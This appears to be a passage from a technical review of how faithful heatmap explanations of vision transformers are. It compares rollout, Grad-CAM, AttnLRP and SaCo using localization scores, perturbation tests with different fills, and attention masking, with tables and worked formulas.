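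These results are less well supported than those for the wafers. They come from one training run and 200 images, and the study gives no random ranking for comparison. Even RISE was unstable as a reference. Its score on the vision transformer went from 0.656 to 0.989 when the researchers doubled the resolution of its masks and tested 50 images. They do not claim a universal ranking of methods, and they treat faithfulness as a joint property of the model, the heatmap method and the way of removing pixels.

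### When better localization comes with lower faithfulness

On the same product photographs, rollout overlapped best with the defect masks, with an IoU of 0.244 compared with 0.102 to 0.141 for the other networks' maps. The map that best located the defects was therefore the worst at ranking the pixels the model used. The IoU values are low partly because the study marked the highest-valued half of each map, so a defect covering 5% of an image could not score above 0.10.

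*Playing the Network Backward* found a similar conflict within its own routing method. The researchers chose one group of settings for localization and another for faithfulness. The next table gives attribution localization (higher is better) and the area under the curve for removing the top 20% of pixels (lower is better). AttnLRP is a form of LRP that also passes relevance through the softmax and the query-key product.

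| Method | Attribution localization | Area, top 20% removed |
|---|---|---|
| Routing method, standard settings | 0.509 | 6.97 |
| Routing method, best settings for localization | 0.711 | 7.48 |
| AttnLRP | 0.644 | 6.43 |

Tuning for localization raised the localization score by 0.202 but made the pixel ranking worse. The 95% confidence intervals for the area do not overlap between the tuned method (7.31 to 7.64) and AttnLRP (6.23 to 6.62). Choosing the settings for faithfulness instead lowered the area to 6.78, still above AttnLRP's.

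A four-patch example shows how the conflict can arise. Two patches of a boat's hull add 3 and 0 to the "boat" logit, a patch of water adds 2, and a patch of sky adds 0. A map that scores the patches by these contributions has an attribution localization of 3/5 = 0.6. Removing patches in its order leaves logits of 2, 0, 0 and 0, an average of 0.5. A map that marks only the hull has a perfect localization score of 1. But it removes the hull patch that adds 0 before the water, which leaves logits of 2, 2, 0 and 0, an average of 1. The routing method's paper likewise warns that sharper maps can remove evidence outside the mask that the network used.

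A method can do well on both localization and faithfulness, as AttnLRP does, and the plain gradient does badly on both. Still, across the 11 entries in the paper's main comparison for the vision transformer, the two rankings have a correlation of only about 0.2. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) explains that disagreement is to be expected because tests against human masks assume the model relies on the same regions as people do. It adds that such tests don't work when the model's prediction is wrong, since the mask then shows an object that the model failed to recognize.

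### Perturbation tests depend on how patches disappear

Perturbation tests settled the cases above, but their results depend on how the pixels are replaced. A photograph with black squares in it is unlike the training data, so the model's output may fall because of the squares rather than the missing evidence. Blurring can instead remove too little of the evidence. On the wafers, rollout's area rose from 0.221 with zeros to 0.693 with blurring. Jia and colleagues suggest that a compact defect remains visible enough after blurring for the classifier to recognize it.

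*Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen, 2026) compares four ways of removing patches from breast MRI scans. Three fill the patches with an extremely dark value, an extremely bright value or the lowest value in the scan, and the fourth hides them from the attention computation. The model applies a pretrained vision transformer to each slice of a scan and combines the slices with a second transformer. It classifies each scan as showing no lesion, a benign lesion or a malignant lesion. The table gives the area under the model's confidence curve as patches are removed, where lower is better.

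| How patches disappear | Random order | Gradient-weighted rollout | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black fill | 0.355 | 0.346 | 0.347 |
| White fill | 0.409 | 0.342 | 0.332 |
| Lowest value in the scan | 0.476 | 0.327 | 0.323 |
| Attention masking | 0.512 | 0.336 | 0.336 |

With black fill, the best method beat a random order by only 0.009, compared with 0.176 under attention masking. This is likely because a few black patches wiped out the prediction, whichever patches they replaced. The random order scored 0.355, close to the average confidence of one third that a three-class model has when it gives the same output for every scan.

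Poolpol and colleagues conclude that methods perform much like random masking under fixed-value fills, but their results support this only for black fills. They also stress that the ranking of methods depends on the fill, but the evidence is thin for the two best methods, which differ by at most 0.010 and have overlapping confidence intervals. In *Evaluating the Explainability of Vision Transformers in Medical Imaging*, Barekatain and Glocker found Grad-CAM better than gradient-weighted rollout on blood cell images and breast ultrasound scans.

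Attention masking usually works by setting a patch's attention scores to minus infinity before the softmax. The patch's weight becomes zero, and the remaining weights grow until they again sum to one. In a single attention step, let o be the output, a_j the weight of patch j and v_j its value vector. Masking the patch changes the output by

$$o'-o=\frac{a_j}{1-a_j}\,(o-v_j).$$

In the dog-and-cat model, masking the dog patch gives the cat patch all of the attention, and the probability of "dog" drops from 0.60 to 0.12. Setting the dog patch's value vector to zero, as in an earlier section, lowered it only to 0.31. Masking shows what the model would do with only the other patches, while zeroing the value vector shows what happens if the dog patch keeps its share of attention but contributes nothing.

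Attention masking avoids strange pixel values, but a model trained only on complete images may still behave oddly when most patches are missing. Masking a patch has a larger effect when its attention a_j is high, because the effect scales with a_j/(1 − a_j), unless the patch's value vector is close to the output. The test may therefore favour attention-based maps, much as blanking out pixels favours RISE.

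To isolate the benefit of class information, the researchers in the breast MRI study also made a class-agnostic variant of each class-specific method by averaging its maps over the three classes. With attention masking, gradient-weighted rollout scored 0.336 in its normal form and 0.409 as a variant, close to plain rollout's 0.413. Most of the normal form's advantage over plain rollout in this test therefore seems to come from class information. The comparison is imperfect because the variants also used the absolute values of gradients, whereas the normal versions kept only positive gradients.

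The model was right on only 57% of the 116 test scans. A heatmap should be faithful to a poor model too, but the ranking of the methods may differ for a stronger one. More generally, Sarpong and Commey (2026) point out in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that every such method makes assumptions, including about what a missing feature means, and they recommend reporting these along with the heatmap.

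### Removing one group at a time

Most perturbation tests remove patches cumulatively, so they measure the effect of a low-ranked patch only after removing all the higher-ranked ones. *On the Faithfulness of Vision Transformer Explanations* (Wu, Kang and colleagues, 2024) proposed the Salience-guided Faithfulness Coefficient (SaCo) to avoid this. SaCo sorts the pixels by heatmap score and divides them into K equal-sized groups. It then replaces one group at a time with the image's mean value and records how far the predicted class's probability falls.

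Let s_i be the total heatmap score of group i, with group 1 the highest. For each pair i < j, the weight w_ij is s_i − s_j if removing group i has at least as large an effect as removing group j, and −(s_i − s_j) otherwise. The coefficient is

$$F_{\text{SaCo}}=\frac{\sum_{i<j}w_{ij}}{\sum_{i<j}|w_{ij}|} ,$$

which ranges from −1 to 1. If three groups have scores of 6, 3 and 1, and removing them lowers the probability by 0.30, 0.05 and 0.10, the weights are 3, 5 and −2, and the coefficient is 6/10 = 0.6.

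Unlike a removal curve, SaCo uses the size of the scores as well as their order. Adding a constant to every patch's score doesn't change the coefficient, but squaring the scores raises it to 0.77 in the example, even though the ranking stays the same. SaCo can therefore give a sharper map a higher value, as attribution localization can.

Wu and colleagues applied SaCo to ten methods, three vision transformers and three image datasets. SaCo's rankings correlated at only 0.18 to 0.22 with those from four established perturbation scores, which correlated with one another at 0.48 on average. Wu and colleagues also found that the established scores did not reliably distinguish some advanced methods from random maps, and that using gradients and combining layers each raised the SaCo scores of attention-based maps. The low correlations show that SaCo measures something different from the established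 scores, but not that it measures faithfulness more accurately.

Removing groups separately can also miss important patches. Suppose a model recognizes a dog from either ear and is just as confident with one ear missing. If the ears fall into different groups, removing either group has no effect, and SaCo penalizes a map that correctly ranks both ears first. Cumulative removal would detect their importance once both were gone. Kurek, Trejter and colleagues (2025), in *[Re] Improving Interpretation Faithfulness for Vision Transformers*, list independence between such contributions as one of the assumptions behind the usual idea of faithfulness. The ears violate this assumption, and a single score per patch cannot express that either ear is enough.

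SaCo also tests only the predicted class, so a class-agnostic map can score well. It still replaces pixels with an artificial value, although it alters less of the image at a time.

Chen and Nordling (2026), in *Explaining RhythmFormer*, adapted SaCo to a transformer that estimates a person's pulse from video of the face. They replaced the fall in probability with the average absolute change in the predicted pulse wave. Because this measures only the size of a region's effect, a region that misled the model counts as much as one that improved the estimate. Beyond Intuition, which combines gradients with a version of rollout that takes the value vectors into account, did best of the four methods, with a coefficient of 0.92 on one model and one dataset.

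The pulse model restricts attention to selected regions by setting all other weights to zero. Chen and Nordling found that rollout restored almost all of these missing connections, which they call leakage. If token 1 attends to token 2, and token 2 attended to token 3 in the layer below, rollout gives token 1 a share of token 3. This is an error if the map is meant to show which regions a layer selected, but correct if it is meant to show where information could have come from.

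Stability cannot replace any of these tests, because a map with the same bright spot at the centre of every image is perfectly stable but reflects nothing about the model. Earlier work defined a vision transformer as "faithful" if its top-ranked patches and its predictions change little when the input changes slightly. Kurek and colleagues objected that this definition emphasizes stability alone.

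### Matching the checks to the claim

The last column of the table lists the evidence a claim still needs after the two checks. Removal tests should include a random ranking for comparison and more than one way of removing patches.

| Claim about the bright patches | Class-specificity check | Randomization test | Further evidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| They show why "dog" beat "cat" | Identical maps rule this out if the evidence differs | A method that never responds to the classifier head cannot support this | Removing them narrows the gap between the two logits |
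| They raised the "dog" logit | Identical maps for classes with different evidence rule this out as a general reading | A method that never responds to the classifier head cannot support this | Removing them lowers the "dog" logit |
| The model's prediction depended on them | Identical maps do not rule this out for the predicted class | A map that stays the same with all weights random gives no support | Removing them lowers the predicted class's output |
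| They reach the [CLS] token | Identical maps are correct | Randomizing the classifier head should not change the map | Masking them changes the final [CLS] vector |
| They receive the most attention in a given layer | Identical maps are correct | The map should change only if that layer's attention changes | The map matches the stored attention weights, head by head |
| They cover the labelled object | Maps must differ if the image contains several labelled classes | No bearing, since a good outline need not depend on this model | Localization scores beat those of a fixed centre map |
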